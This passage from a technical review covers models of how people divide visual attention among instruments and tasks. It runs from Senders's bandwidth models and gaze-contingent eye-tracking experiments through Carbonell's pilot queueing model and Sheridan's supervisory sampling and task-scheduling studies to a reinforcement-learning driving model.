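The slope fell from 1.00 in the easiest layout to 0.44 in the hardest. The students looked at the fastest dial more than four times as often as at the slowest in the easiest layout (0.55 and 0.13 glances per second), but less than twice as often in the hardest (0.43 and 0.25).

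Eisma and colleagues attribute this to the effort of moving the eyes, one of the factors in the later SEEV model. However, the slope does not fall steadily with the calculated distance, and layout 6 stands out. It has a fast dial in the middle, as do the other three layouts with the steepest slopes. Which dials are in the middle seems to matter most. People tend to look there anyway, and from there they can see more of the other dials.

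Layout could also explain some of the difference between Senders's four-dial and six-dial lines. Here, a change of layout alone more than doubled the slope, and the NASA report does not give the arrangements his students saw.

#### How many crossings the students caught

The students caught only about half of the crossings, 48 percent in the first video and 51 percent in the last. The researchers counted a crossing as detected if a student pressed the space bar within half a second before or after it. They included early presses because a student watching a pointer approach the line can anticipate the crossing. The median time of the press nearest to a crossing was 0.06 seconds after it. The scoring program went through the crossings in order and matched each with the nearest unused press.

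This method makes the score approximate. A student who noticed a crossing but pressed the space bar 0.6 seconds later got no credit. But the space bar did not register which dial a press was for, and with a crossing about every second, a press at a random moment had a better than even chance of falling within half a second of one. Some of the detections were therefore probably luck, and students may have noticed and answered fewer than half of the crossings in time.

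Eisma gives the scores for each bandwidth:

| Bandwidth (Hz) | Crossings detected |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 48% |
| 0.12 | 47% |
| 0.20 | 51% |
| 0.32 | 52% |
| 0.48 | 50% |

The periodic model gives no reason to expect the worst result on the slowest dial. The students looked at that dial more than three times as often as the sampling theorem requires and still missed over two-thirds of its crossings. A person can glance often enough to reconstruct a signal but fail to respond to a crossing within half a second, because the glance has to come at the right time and a slow pointer gives little visible warning. The 31 percent of crossings caught on this dial is less certain than the other figures because so slow a pointer crosses its line only a few times in 90 seconds. Scores for single dials ranged from 16 to 66 percent, with the lowest for the slowest dial in the hardest layout.

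### Taking away peripheral vision

If the students noticed fast pointers from the corner of the eye, they did not need to know anything about bandwidth. In a pilot test for the 2018 study, one person did the task satisfactorily while looking only at the center of the screen. The dials in that test were larger and had upright red threshold lines, which made them easier to read with peripheral vision than the dials in the main experiment.

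Eisma and colleagues tested the idea in their 2023 experiment, in which 33 students watched the seven videos from 2018, each cut to 60 seconds. In half of the trials, the students watched through a *gaze-contingent window*, a circle that followed their eyes and showed only what was inside it. The window was 8.3 degrees across, and each dial was 5.3 degrees. Looking between two dials did not help, because the window then showed only a thin slice of each.

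| | Whole screen | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of glance rate against bandwidth | 0.47 | 0.095 |
| Extra share of time per hertz of bandwidth, in percentage points | 33.6 | 13.9 |
| Crossings detected | 46.8% | 31.1% |
| Presses per second | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Presses per second that matched no crossing | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Even the steepest slope for any student looking through the window, 0.34, was below the average slope for the whole screen. In the layout with the two slowest dials in the middle, the average slope was −0.04, so the students looked at the fast dials no more often than at the slow ones. They still spent somewhat more time on the fast dials because their glances there lasted longer.

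The students also pressed the space bar less often when they viewed the screen through the window. About 84 percent of those presses matched a crossing, compared with 80 percent when they could see the whole screen, so they detected fewer crossings mainly because they responded less often.

The effect of pointer speed almost disappeared. With the whole screen visible, the students again tended to look at fast-moving dials, but through the window they looked at a dial about equally often at any speed. So they had been detecting the movement with peripheral vision. The effect of pointer position weakened but did not disappear. This result bears most directly on conditional sampling, because through the window students could know about the other dials only from earlier glances. They may have looked more at pointers near the threshold because they remembered that these were close and went back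 early, as in Elkind's model. Eisma and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that students who found a pointer near the threshold stayed to watch it. They also cite their earlier finding that people could hardly remember the pointer angles immediately after a video, which would make it hard to use the last reading to time the next glance.

With the window, people get information only from the dial they are looking at, as Senders assumed. Yet bandwidth predicted glance rate worst in this condition. The result applies to beginners, though, and they showed signs of learning. With the window, the extra share of time a dial got for each additional hertz of bandwidth rose from 10 percentage points in the first 15 seconds of a video to 16 in the last 15 seconds. Detection rose from 29 percent in the first window video to 34 percent in the last.

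Senders's more practiced students may have learned which dials to watch. When one student's fastest dial failed in 1964, she kept looking at it for several minutes, even though there was no needle movement to attract her eyes.

### Simulating the models

Bakay (2022), in *Effect of gaze-contingent windows on visual sampling*, ran Senders's models on the videos from the 2023 experiment and compared them with the students. All three models predicted that glance rates would rise far more steeply with bandwidth than the students' did. Bakay calculated a slope of 0.51 for the students with the whole screen visible, compared with 1.38 for the periodic model, 1.45 for the random model and 3.95 for the conditional model.

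The failure of the conditional model is little evidence for or against Elkind's rule, because Bakay used a different one. In the simulation, the next glance at a dial is due when the pointer's *expected* position reaches the threshold. The expected position is ρ(τ)Y and the threshold is zero, so the glance is due when the autocorrelation reaches zero, whatever the last reading was. This gives each dial a fixed sampling interval, as in periodic sampling, so it is not surprising that Bakay found no clear relationship between pointer position and gaze in this simulation.

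Bakay also tried three rules that assume an observer can see all the dials at once. Always looking at the pointer closest to its threshold gave a slope of 0.20, always looking at the one due to cross soonest gave 0.99, and always looking at the fastest gave 1.35. The students' slope lies between the first two, but none of the rules describes the students' behavior well. The closest-pointer rule, for example, produces shorter glances at fast dials, while the students' glances at them were longer.

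### Averages and single glances

The linear relationship between bandwidth and glance rate is the part of the periodic model that has held up best. It appeared in Senders's handful of trained students and again in 86 beginners. When needles differ only in speed, conditional sampling also makes the average glance rate proportional to bandwidth, as any sensible way of checking limits would, so counting glances cannot show which of the two models is right. Someone who wants only the average load of a panel may therefore not need to choose between them if the needles have similar ranges and limits.

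Measurements have not supported the theorem's value of 2 for the number in front of W. In 2018, the measured number ranged from 0.38 to 1.00 depending on the layout, even with the same bandwidths. A designer can use 2W to calculate an ideal observer's load, but needs measurements from a similar panel with a similar layout to predict how often real people will look.

The periodic model does not correctly predict when single glances happen, since people look at a dial more when its pointer is moving fast or is near the threshold. Senders also assumed that the choice of dial does not depend on the previous look, which seems doubtful. Eisma counted 104,871 eye movements between dials in the 2018 data. Sixty-four percent went to the next dial across, up or down, compared with 47 percent if all the paths had been equally likely. Only 6 percent went along the longest diagonals, compared with an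 expected 13 percent. The comparison is rough because the students did not look at all the dials equally often, but they clearly preferred short movements.

The timing of glances matters most for missed events. An observer who looks at a dial every five seconds on average may catch nearly every crossing if the glances come when the pointer is close to the line, but may miss most of them if the glances come at other times.

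## Carbonell's model of instruments waiting in a queue

Conditional sampling gives the time when the next glance at a single dial is due, but a pilot may have two instruments due at once and can look at only one. Jaime Carbonell, who worked with Senders at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, published a model of this choice in 1966. Looking at one instrument postpones looking at all the others, and something may go wrong on them in the meantime. In his model, the pilot therefore always looks at the instrument where the risk of not looking is greatest.

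The risk depends on how likely a reading is to pass a danger limit and on how much harm that would do. Senders and colleagues, who set out the model in full in their 1969 report, give examples. A fuel gauge changes very slowly, but an unexpected change could be disastrous. An aircraft's roll angle can change quickly, though in some conditions an error in it does little harm. During a landing, the altimeter changes fast and an error could do great harm. Carbonell's model takes account of both an instrument's importance, which the Air Force researchers had used to explain frequent glances, and the bandwidth of its signal, which Senders had used in his 1955 model.

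### The risk of not looking

For each instrument, P is the probability that its value is beyond the limit at this moment, given what the pilot last read and how long ago. C is the cost of passing the limit, on any scale that allows comparisons between instruments. It stays the same during one phase of flight and changes when the pilot goes from, say, level flight to landing. The total risk of looking at nothing is the sum, over all the instruments, of

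C × P/(1 − P)

The fraction P/(1 − P) is the odds that the value is beyond its limit. Looking at an instrument removes the pilot's uncertainty about it and so takes its term out of the sum. The pilot therefore reduces the total most by looking at the instrument with the largest term.

Suppose a pilot has three instruments to choose from:

| Instrument | Cost, C | Probability, P | C × P | C × P/(1 − P) |
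|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Heading indicator | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Airspeed indicator | 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The total risk is 1.53. Looking at the heading indicator lowers it to 0.86, while looking at the altimeter lowers it only to 1.00. The pilot therefore looks at the heading indicator, even though it has the lowest cost of the three instruments. If risk were calculated as cost times probability, the usual formula for expected loss, the pilot would look at the altimeter instead.

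Carbonell wanted the pilot to look at every instrument eventually, which the product C × P would not guarantee. The product can never be larger than C, so the heading indicator's value could never exceed 1 however long the pilot ignored it. If the altimeter's probability always climbed back above 0.10 before the pilot's next choice, the pilot would choose the altimeter every time. The odds have no upper limit, so if the pilot keeps neglecting the heading indicator, its term rises to 9 when P reaches 0.9 and to 99 when P reaches 0.99.

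Senders and colleagues give this as the reason for dividing by 1 − P, but they do not derive the formula from more basic assumptions. Other formulas would also ensure that no instrument waits forever, and they can lead to different choices. With −C × log(1 − P), for example, the altimeter in the table narrowly takes priority over the heading indicator. The case for the exact formula therefore depends on how well it fits the behavior of real pilots.

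### One decision after another

Calculating P requires a forecast of each instrument's reading. In Elkind's version of conditional sampling, a needle tends to drift back to its mean by itself. Carbonell thought this was wrong for a high-performance aircraft, which stays off course until the pilot corrects it. In his model, the expected value stays at the last reading if the pilot does nothing. If the pilot makes a correction, the expected error shrinks in proportion to e^(−Kt), where t is the time since the reading and K measures how quickly the correction works.

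The uncertainty around this forecast grows with time. Its variance is

σ²[1 − ρ(t)² + Ht]

As before, σ is the standard deviation of the signal's random fluctuations and ρ is their autocorrelation. H, which Carbonell called the divergence, is a small number that accounts for the pilot forgetting the reading and worrying about a steady drift.

Suppose an instrument has a limit 2 standard deviations away on each side, a time constant of 10 seconds and an H of 0.01 per second. After a reading exactly on the desired value, P is about 1 percent after 4 seconds, 4 percent after 10 seconds and 16 percent after 100 seconds. Without the divergence, P would never rise above 4.6 percent. After a reading 1 standard deviation towards a limit, P reaches 10 percent in 4 seconds if the pilot does nothing, but only 2 percent if the pilot's correction removes about two-thirds of the expected error in that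 time. A pilot who has just corrected an error can therefore wait longer before reading the instrument again.

Each decision in the model takes 0.4 seconds. In the example above, the pilot looks at the heading indicator and finds it close to the desired value, so its probability falls almost to zero. The pilot learns nothing about the other two instruments during those 0.4 seconds, so their probabilities rise, say from 0.05 to 0.06 for the altimeter and from 0.10 to 0.12 for the airspeed indicator. Their terms are now 0.64 and 0.41, so the pilot looks at the altimeter next. If the heading had been near its limit, its probability would have risen sharply again, and the pilot might have looked at it a second time. The model treats a long glance as several consecutive looks at the same instrument.

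Carbonell described this as a queue with one server, the pilot. An instrument rejoins the queue as soon as the pilot has looked at it. The order of service depends on risk, which changes as the instruments wait, not on which one joined the queue first. Mathematicians had already studied queues in which customers gain priority by waiting, but even a simplified version of Carbonell's problem was too hard to solve with a formula, so he simulated it on a computer. Senders later returned to queues in *A Queueing Model of Monitoring and Supervisory Behaviour* (Senders and Posner, 1976), and waiting time also appears in later estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise.

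The first simulations used random numbers as instrument readings. The researchers could change the constants to give the simulated pilot a light, normal or excessive workload. The pilot looked at the instruments at nearly regular intervals when the divergence was set high, so that time mattered more than the last reading, and at irregular intervals when the last reading was given more weight. Carbonell's model can therefore behave much like Senders's periodic observer or like a conditional sampler, depending on its constants.

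### Three pilots in a Link trainer

To test the model on real pilots, Senders and colleagues needed to know where a pilot was looking and what the instruments were showing. They used a Link C-11B flight simulator, which they adjusted to fly more like a modern fighter. The pilots were three Massachusetts Air National Guard officers, Dante Memmolo, Philip McNamara and James Fisher, who were in their early forties and had between 5,200 and 7,000 hours of flying experience. After five hours of practice, they flew an instrument approach to Boston's Logan Airport, which took about nine minutes.

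The researchers pricked the skin around each pilot's eyes and attached silver electrodes, which picked up small changes in voltage as the eyes moved. The pilots said the electrodes and wires bothered them less than an oxygen mask and helmet. A computer stored the reading of every instrument ten times per second, which the Air Force films had not done.

The eye recordings showed side-to-side movements better than up-and-down ones. The vertical signal drifted, and the people reading the traces often had to use the movements before and after to work out which of the three rows of instruments a pilot was looking at. When a pilot talked, the face muscles sometimes made the trace unreadable.

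A pilot who is descending wants the altitude to fall, so only departures from the intended descent call for attention. The researchers therefore estimated what the pilot had been trying to do, drew it as a series of straight lines and subtracted it from the recording. The power of the airspeed signal starts to fall off at a certain frequency, and in one example the subtraction raised that frequency from 0.09 to 0.5 radians per second. The estimated bandwidth of the airspeed depended heavily on the researchers' judgment of what the pilot intended.

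The researchers divided the flight into three phases: level flight with the start of a descent, a 360-degree turn, and the final approach to the runway. They then ran the queueing model on seven combinations of pilot and phase. Each run consisted of 240 looks of 0.4 seconds, or 96 seconds of flight. Whenever the simulated pilot looked at an instrument, the program supplied the corrected value from the real pilot's flight at that moment. The researchers then compared each instrument's share of the 240 looks with its share for the real pilot.

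They tested the sampling-theorem model on the same flights. It predicts that each instrument's share of a pilot's time equals its share of the total bandwidth. These are the correlations between predicted and observed shares for the first two phases:

| Pilot | Phase | Sampling-theorem model | Queueing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memmolo | Level flight and descent | 0.905 | 0.966 |
| Memmolo | Turn | 0.730 | 0.974 |
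| McNamara | Level flight and descent | 0.190 | 0.994 |
| McNamara | Turn | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| Fisher | Turn | 0.903 | 0.984 |

The queueing model did better than the sampling-theorem model in all five cases. The sampling-theorem model did well in three of them but failed almost completely for McNamara in level flight. It predicted that he would look at the altimeter far more than he did, and at the airspeed indicator far less.

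On the final approach, the sampling-theorem model's correlations for McNamara were between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on the run and on which instruments the researchers included. For Fisher they were between −0.15 and −0.49, so he tended to look less at the instruments that, according to the model, he should have looked at more. The sums of squares that Senders and colleagues published imply that the queueing model's correlations were above 0.9 for McNamara and about 0.84 for Fisher.

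The queueing model's predictions were also close in absolute terms. The average error per instrument ranged from 1 to 3.6 percentage points across pilots and phases. The table gives the percentage of looks for two of the pilots during the turn.

| Instrument | Memmolo, observed | Memmolo, model | Fisher, observed | Fisher, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | 25.0 | 27.9 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| Airspeed | 7.0 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 8.0 |
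| Altimeter | 25.4 | 20.4 | 14.4 | 15.8 |
| Pitch and roll | 41.9 | 43.8 | 36.4 | 39.1 |
| Rate of climb | 0.7 | 0.0 | 14.4 | 15.4 |

Senders and colleagues conclude that the model accounts for more than 95 percent of the variance overall. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because they seem to have compared the squared errors with the squares of the shares. By that measure, a model that gave every instrument an equal share would explain 74 percent. The usual method compares the squared errors with the squared differences between each share and the average share, which gives about 91 percent overall, ranging from 99 percent for McNamara in level flight to 58 percent for Fisher on the final approach. These are still good results, except perhaps the 58 percent.

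### How much of the fit was tuning

The queueing model needs five constants for each signal. The researchers measured two of them, the size and speed of the fluctuations, from the recordings. They based the other three (the limit, the cost and the divergence) on a questionnaire that the pilots filled in after their flights. The pilots rated the importance of each instrument in each phase. They also gave the smallest deviation they could notice, the deviation they wanted to stay within and the deviation that would call for emergency action. Finally, they drew curves showing how their concern would grow from calm to panic if an instrument stopped working.

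The researchers had a lot of freedom in how they used these answers. They tried limits between the deviations that the pilots had listed, and they multiplied all the divergences by a common factor chosen through trial runs. The pilots had given their costs both as numbers and as graphs, which did not fully agree. The researchers generally used the numbers, but used the graphs in a couple of cases where they worked better.

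In two cases the researchers chose between a pilot's conflicting answers. McNamara had erased his costs for the final approach and written in new ones. The new costs gave poor results, so the researchers used the erased ones, which they could still read. Memmolo had first marked the rate-of-climb indicator as not applicable in one phase, then gave it a cost. The recordings showed that he practically never looked at it, and the researchers found that a cost of zero worked best. The model's correct prediction that Memmolo would ignore this instrument during the turn may therefore depend partly on the recordings it was supposed to predict.

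Senders and colleagues suggest that when pilots think too hard about something they do automatically, they describe it less accurately. That is plausible and may explain why first answers worked better. But the researchers knew which answers were better only because they had already seen where the pilots looked. They also changed how the model handled the speed of the signals after early runs showed a pattern in its errors.

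The high correlations therefore show that Carbonell's model can reproduce a pilot's division of attention once someone has adjusted its constants to that pilot and phase of flight, but not how well it would predict the glances of a new pilot, or of the same pilot on another flight with the constants unchanged. The comparison with the sampling-theorem model is also uneven, because that model used nothing the pilots said. Senders and colleagues admitted that the tuning reflected their incomplete knowledge of what the constants meant, and thought it too early to use the model to design instrument panels.

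The scoring also does not test the timing of glances, on which missed events depend. Carbonell's main claim is about timing, since his pilot looks at whichever instrument carries the greatest risk at that moment. But the researchers compared only the total shares over about a minute and a half, so a simulated pilot who picked instruments at random, in the right proportions, would have scored just as well.

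A stricter test would compare short sequences of the model's choices with the pilot's glances. The recordings contained the necessary information, and Senders and colleagues recommended this comparison but had not yet made it. The people who read the eye traces had noticed what looked like standard scanning patterns, which differed from pilot to pilot. A pilot who follows a habitual pattern is not choosing the riskiest instrument afresh every 0.4 seconds, even if the pattern gives each instrument about the right share.

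### Monitoring a signal and controlling it

The sampling-theorem model failed most badly when the pilots had the most to do. Senders's students only watched their dials and could not affect the needles, whereas a pilot responds to each reading by moving the controls, which changes what the instrument shows next.

The difference is clear on the final approach, when the pilot follows two radio beams. The *localizer* needle shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the correct path, and the *glide path* needle shows whether it is too high or too low. A pilot who watches these needles closely and corrects every small error keeps them almost still. The recorded signal is then weak and slow, so the sampling-theorem model predicts that the pilot hardly needed to look at them.

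This seems to have happened with Fisher. The bandwidth of his localizer and glide path signals was 0.018 Hz, compared with 0.12 Hz for McNamara. The sampling-theorem model predicted that Fisher would spend about 1 percent of his time on these two needles, but in one run he spent 23 percent on them. The engine-speed indicator had the highest bandwidth, and the model predicted that he would spend 26 percent of his time on it, but he spent 3 percent.

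Senders and colleagues infer that Fisher controlled the aircraft more tightly than McNamara. They argue that a pilot in control responds to what the instruments could show as well as to what they do show. Fisher knew how quickly the aircraft would leave the beam if he stopped correcting it, so he kept looking at needles that barely moved. His attention kept the needles steady, but the model treated their steadiness as a reason for him to look elsewhere. With tight enough control, the relationship between bandwidth and attention can reverse, which would explain the negative correlations.

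Measurement error may explain some of the failure. The bandwidth of a very weak signal is hard to estimate, and the researchers called their estimates for this phase "dubious at best". The recordings may also have contained vibration or electrical noise that a pilot would ignore but the computer counted as part of the signal. Both problems would be worst for the instruments that Fisher controlled best, so we cannot tell from his data how much of the mismatch came from each cause.

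Carbonell's model handles control better because it calculates what might happen while the pilot is looking away, and because an instrument with a high cost attracts looks even if its needle is steady. But two of its five constants came from recordings of signals that the pilot had already corrected, so good control makes an instrument look safer in this model too. The costs and other adjustable constants then have to make up the difference. This may be one reason the queueing model also did worst on the final approach. Senders and colleagues attribute the poorer result mainly to the two extra signals and to the links between instruments, which the model ignores. During an approach, for example, a change in rate of climb gives the pilot some warning of a change in altitude.

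In principle, a modeler could calculate how the aircraft would move if the pilot looked away, instead of relying on the corrected recordings. Clement and colleagues had taken a step in this direction by estimating instrument signals from the dynamics of the aircraft and its pilot.

The difference between monitoring and controlling also matters for people who supervise automated systems. When an autopilot takes over, the pilot no longer has to move the controls. Senders and colleagues predicted that the pilot would then behave like someone watching dials, so the simple bandwidth models would apply again. Their pilots flew by hand, so they did not test this prediction, and pilots using an autopilot may still look at the instruments as often as before.

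## Sheridan's models of when to look and which task to serve

In Carbonell's model, the pilot is always looking at some instrument and only has to choose which one. A person supervising machines that mostly run themselves also has to decide whether to look at all, because looking takes time or effort that could go to something else. In *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970), Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated how long a supervisor should wait between looks to get the most value from a process. He asked whether the next reading was worth the time or effort, whereas Senders had asked how many readings it takes to reconstruct a signal.

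### The price of a look

In Sheridan's model, the supervisor reads the state of the process, x, and resets the controls to the best setting, u, given that reading. A function V(x, u) gives the value per second of having the controls at u when the process is in state x. The setting suits the process at first, but the process keeps changing and the reading goes out of date. Let v(t) be the expected value per second, t seconds after a look. If each look costs C and the supervisor looks every T seconds, the average net value per second is

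(1/T) × [∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt − C]

The best wait is the T that maximizes this. To find v(t) before looking, the supervisor works out the best setting and its expected value for each possible reading, then averages those values, weighted by how likely each reading is. Statisticians call this preposterior analysis.

Suppose a supervisor has to match a control to a quantity that drifts at random, up as often as down. The penalty, in points per second, is the square of the mismatch. It is zero just after a look, and on average it grows by D points per second for every second that passes, so its average over the whole wait is DT/2. The total cost per second is then C/T + DT/2, which is lowest when

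T = √(2C/D)

If a look costs 8 points and D is 1, the best wait is 4 seconds.

| Wait (seconds) | Cost of looking, per second | Average penalty, per second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

If the penalty for each look is four times as large, a person should look half as often. The total penalty changes little near the best interval between looks. Looking every 3 or every 5 seconds raises it at most 4 percent above the minimum, so people may find it hard to discover the best interval by trial and error.

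Sometimes the best policy is never to look. One example is a signal that wanders around a fixed mean, like the filtered noise in the conditional sampling example, with a time constant of 10 seconds. Suppose a supervisor who leaves the control at the mean and never looks loses 1 point per second. If each look carries a penalty of 1 point, looking about every 4 seconds reduces the total loss to 0.57 points per second. If the penalty is 4 points, the best interval is about 12 seconds, and it reduces the loss by less than 1 percent. Above about 4.1 points, no schedule of looks does better than never looking. The sampling theorem cannot lead to this conclusion because it does not include a penalty for looking.

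Looking has different costs in different jobs. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, a review for the US Navy, mentions energy, the hire of a communication channel and the wages of observers. When there are several channels, the cost of looking at one also includes the risk of missing something on another, as in Carbonell's model. Moray therefore extends Sheridan's model by adding to the cost of each look the probability that another channel is due for a look at the same moment. But the cost is in points, so someone must decide how many points a missed event is worth before the probability can be added to it.

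Moray also states the basic rule using the value of the information at the end of the wait instead of its average over the wait. In the example above, that would shorten the calculated wait from 4 seconds to 2.8 and raise the total cost by 6 percent. With either version, the supervisor has to work out the interval and notice when it is over, which Moray points out is an extra task.

### People compared with the optimum

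In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) tested people on a task of this kind. Participants worked at their own pace to predict a random signal, which was white noise passed through a second-order filter. They chose when to sample the signal and where to set a control variable. Their score combined the penalty for sampling, averaged over time, with the mean squared difference between the signal and their setting.

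The participants departed from the best strategy in several consistent ways, such as avoiding long waits even when a long wait was best. Sheridan and Rouse then calculated what kind of signal would have made each person's behavior closest to optimal. They used the difference between that signal and the real one to measure how the person was going wrong.

According to Moray, the participants fell short because they used too little of the available information in their predictions. If so, some of the short waits may have been sensible, because a poor forecaster's setting goes out of date sooner after each look. In the drifting example, someone whose squared error grows four times as fast as necessary should look twice as often. That person would be looking at the right times given their own forecasts, but would still earn less than a better forecaster.

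Tarald Kvålseth compared people with an optimal model again in two experiments published in 1979. Participants only monitored a process in the first experiment, and in the second they also made control actions to cancel an error. The intervals they chose generally differed significantly from the optimal ones, and the size and direction of the difference depended on the experimental condition. When participants only monitored, every participant's intervals were significantly correlated with the optimal intervals, so they adjusted to the conditions even if they got the amounts wrong. With control added, the correlation was significant in only three of eight cases. This model, like the sampling-theorem model in the Link trainer, predicted behavior less well when people had to act on what they saw.

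*Costly information sampling* (2019) reports a pointing experiment in which people weighed the cost of gathering information against the reward they might earn. They adjusted correctly when the costs changed, but almost all gathered more information than was optimal. This agrees with the short waits that Sheridan and Rouse found, and with Moray's reading of the decision literature, that people tend to ask for too much information and make too little use of it. Kvålseth's mixed results, however, are a reason not to treat oversampling as a general law of monitoring.

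### From readings to tasks

In these models, a look is brief compared with the wait between looks. Moray thought this assumption often fails. His example came from recordings of radar operators' eye movements, which he and a colleague coded once per second. The operators seldom looked at the tote board, a display crowded with information, but once they did, they had a 69 percent chance of still looking at it a second later, compared with 40 percent for the radar echo of a fighter aircraft. Working through the board delays looks elsewhere, but cutting the look short means deciding on too little information.

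The conflict gets worse when a channel requires action as well as reading. Changing a drone's route can take ten seconds or more and may be useless if done too late. Unfinished work also accumulates, so an operator who puts off two route changes still has to make both, whereas a pilot who skips several glances at the altimeter can catch up with one.

Queueing theory shows how quickly delays build up. Suppose tasks arrive at random, each takes 5 seconds, and the operator serves them in order. If s is the service time, the average wait before service starts is

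s × load / [2 × (1 − load)]

The load is the arrival rate times the service time, much like the attentional load of a channel. At a load of 75 percent, the average wait is 7.5 seconds. It rises to 22.5 seconds at 90 percent and 47.5 seconds at 95 percent. At 100 percent, the backlog grows without limit unless tasks expire or the operator drops some.

The service time in the formula is partly the operator's choice. Moray cites studies by Sperandio in which air traffic controllers checked fewer facts about each aircraft as traffic increased. When traffic became too heavy, they called in a colleague, refused to take more aircraft, or put the aircraft into rigid flight patterns that needed less attention.

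### Blocks moving towards a deadline

Kamil Tulga, one of Sheridan's doctoral students, built an experiment around these features of tasks. Sheridan and Tulga described it in *A Model for Dynamic Allocation of Human Attention Among Multiple Tasks* (1978) as a simplified version of what a pilot does when managing automatic systems.

Each task was a block on a computer screen. Blocks appeared at random times in three rows and moved steadily towards a deadline, where they vanished. A block's height showed how valuable the task was, and its width showed how much work was left. Participants worked on a block by holding a cursor level with it, which made the block shrink and earned points at a rate proportional to its height. They could work on only one block at a time and aimed to remove as much block area as possible.

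In the baseline condition, a new block appeared in each of the three rows every 20 seconds on average. Each block reached the deadline after 50 seconds and took 5 seconds of work to remove, so removing every block would take 75 percent of the participant's time. The participant earned nothing for a partly finished block. Three people each did a 400-second run in the baseline condition and in each of six others, which changed one thing at a time.

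| Condition | Average load | Share of possible value gained |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 93% |
| Blocks move 2.5 times as fast | 75% | 89% |
| Blocks move at different speeds | 75% | 92% |
| Block values vary more | 75% | 93% |
| Credit for partly finished blocks | 75% | 94% |
| Blocks arrive a quarter sooner | 100% | 80% |
| Work goes half as fast | 150% | 65% |

The loads are calculated from Sheridan and Tulga's averages for arrivals and working speed. Tightening the deadlines from 50 seconds to 20 lowered the participants' score by only four percentage points, because they still had time to spare. Halving their working speed lowered it by 28 points. The score fell by less than half, partly because participants had some spare time at the baseline and could skip the less valuable blocks. When blocks arrived more often, more value was available and participants earned slightly more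 in total, but they missed a fifth of the possible value.

### Planning the next task

The experiment's model starts with the blocks on the screen. It builds possible schedules one task at a time, discarding any in which a task would miss its deadline. If two schedules contain the same tasks and end in the same row, it drops one that earns no more and finishes no sooner than the other. This method, called dynamic programming, avoids working through every possible order in full. The model then carries out the first task of the best remaining schedule. It does not switch back and forth between tasks, since McNaughton proved in 1959 that this gains nothing even when switching carries no penalty. But when a new block appears, the model recalculates and may abandon the current task for a better one.

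An ideal planner would react instantly and weigh every future reward in full. To make the model more like a person, Sheridan and Tulga added three adjustable limits:

- a delay for reacting and deciding;
- a discount, β, on rewards that come later in a planned schedule;
- a discount, γ, on tasks that are still far from their deadlines.

A large β limits the model's planning to the next task, while a large γ gives priority to whatever is about to expire, which Sheridan and Tulga call "putting out bonfires". They compare this rising priority with that of the waiting instruments in Carbonell's model. The two discounts differ because a task with a distant deadline can come first in a plan.

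When all the blocks were on the screen from the start, the model did best with no discounting, as expected. When blocks kept arriving, it did slightly better in some runs with a small β. A made-up example shows why. Task A is worth 2 points, takes 5 seconds and expires in 5 seconds. Task B is worth 10 points, takes 10 seconds and expires in 15. Doing A and then B earns 12 points, so a planner with no discounting starts with A. After 5 seconds, a task C appears that is also worth 10 points and takes 10 seconds, and it expires 15 seconds after it appears. The planner now has time for only one of B and C, so it ends with 12 points. If it had started with B, it could have done C afterwards and earned 20. A planner that counts the second task in a schedule at less than 80 percent of its value starts with B.

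Sheridan and Tulga concluded that a person with many tasks, short deadlines and new tasks constantly arriving should not plan too far ahead, and should mostly do the most important task first, even if another is due sooner. They recommended planning further ahead when few new tasks are likely. This advice depends on the model having no information about future arrivals. *Modeling human decision making behavior in supervisory control* describes another version, in which a Bayesian estimator predicts the tasks likely to appear soon and passes the predictions to the planner. These predictions reduce the need to discount the future.

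Sheridan and Tulga compared the total value gained by the model and by people, but this is a weak test because the model scored about as well as people over a range of settings. They also measured how much of the time the model and the person were working on the same task, a moment-to-moment comparison of the kind Senders and colleagues had wanted for Carbonell's model. This match was best at about the same value of β for several of the participants, which suggests that they discounted later tasks to a similar degree. However, the evidence comes from three people, and the researchers set the reaction time separately for each run.

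Sheridan and Tulga found that the second discount, γ, did not seem to be a very meaningful parameter. Moray, drawing on Tulga's thesis from later in 1978, reports that people under heavier load neglected tasks with time to spare and took less account of what was coming. At low rates they simply picked a task, and they found following a schedule harder. So people may not have a fixed planning style that a single pair of discounts could describe.

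### Overload that feels lighter

Tulga also asked the participants to rate how heavy their workload felt. According to Sheridan's 1983 final report to NASA, *Automation, Supervisory Control and Workload in Flight Management*, the ratings rose with the load as long as the participants could keep up. When the load increased further, the ratings fell, although performance was getting worse. Sheridan suggests that people worried less about the task as they fell behind, and Moray thinks they accepted a lower standard of accuracy. A supervisor who reports a moderate workload could therefore be coping well or have given up on part of the job, and only a record of the missed tasks would show which.

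In a 1980 follow-up, Daryanian studied what affects the perceived workload of the block task. He combined three arrival rates, three block speeds and three working speeds into 27 versions. Three people compared every pair of versions, doing each version for 100 seconds before judging which had the higher workload. Their ratings followed the arrival rate closely but depended little on block speed or working speed.

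This result is odd if load is arrival rate times service time, because slower work should then feel as heavy as more frequent tasks. In Tulga's experiment, slower work also lowered the score most. Sheridan explains that people changed their strategy drastically with the arrival rate but much less with the other two factors. He adds that this may hold only for the ranges Daryanian used. The result is still a reason to be careful with workload ratings, since people may feel the number of demands more than the time each one takes.

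### Learning when to look back at the road

These models require the researcher to specify how information loses value and what each task is worth at each moment. Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025), in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, let a computer learn much of this by trial and error. Their simulated driver has to keep a car on the road while searching for an item on an in-car screen.

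The model consists of three programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. One program drives, losing a point for every tenth of a second off the road and further points for driving too fast or too slowly. A second program searches the screen, losing points for the time it takes and gaining some for finishing. The third, the supervisor, decides which of the two can use the eyes. Its reward is the sum of the other two programs' rewards, with driving counted five times as heavily as searching.

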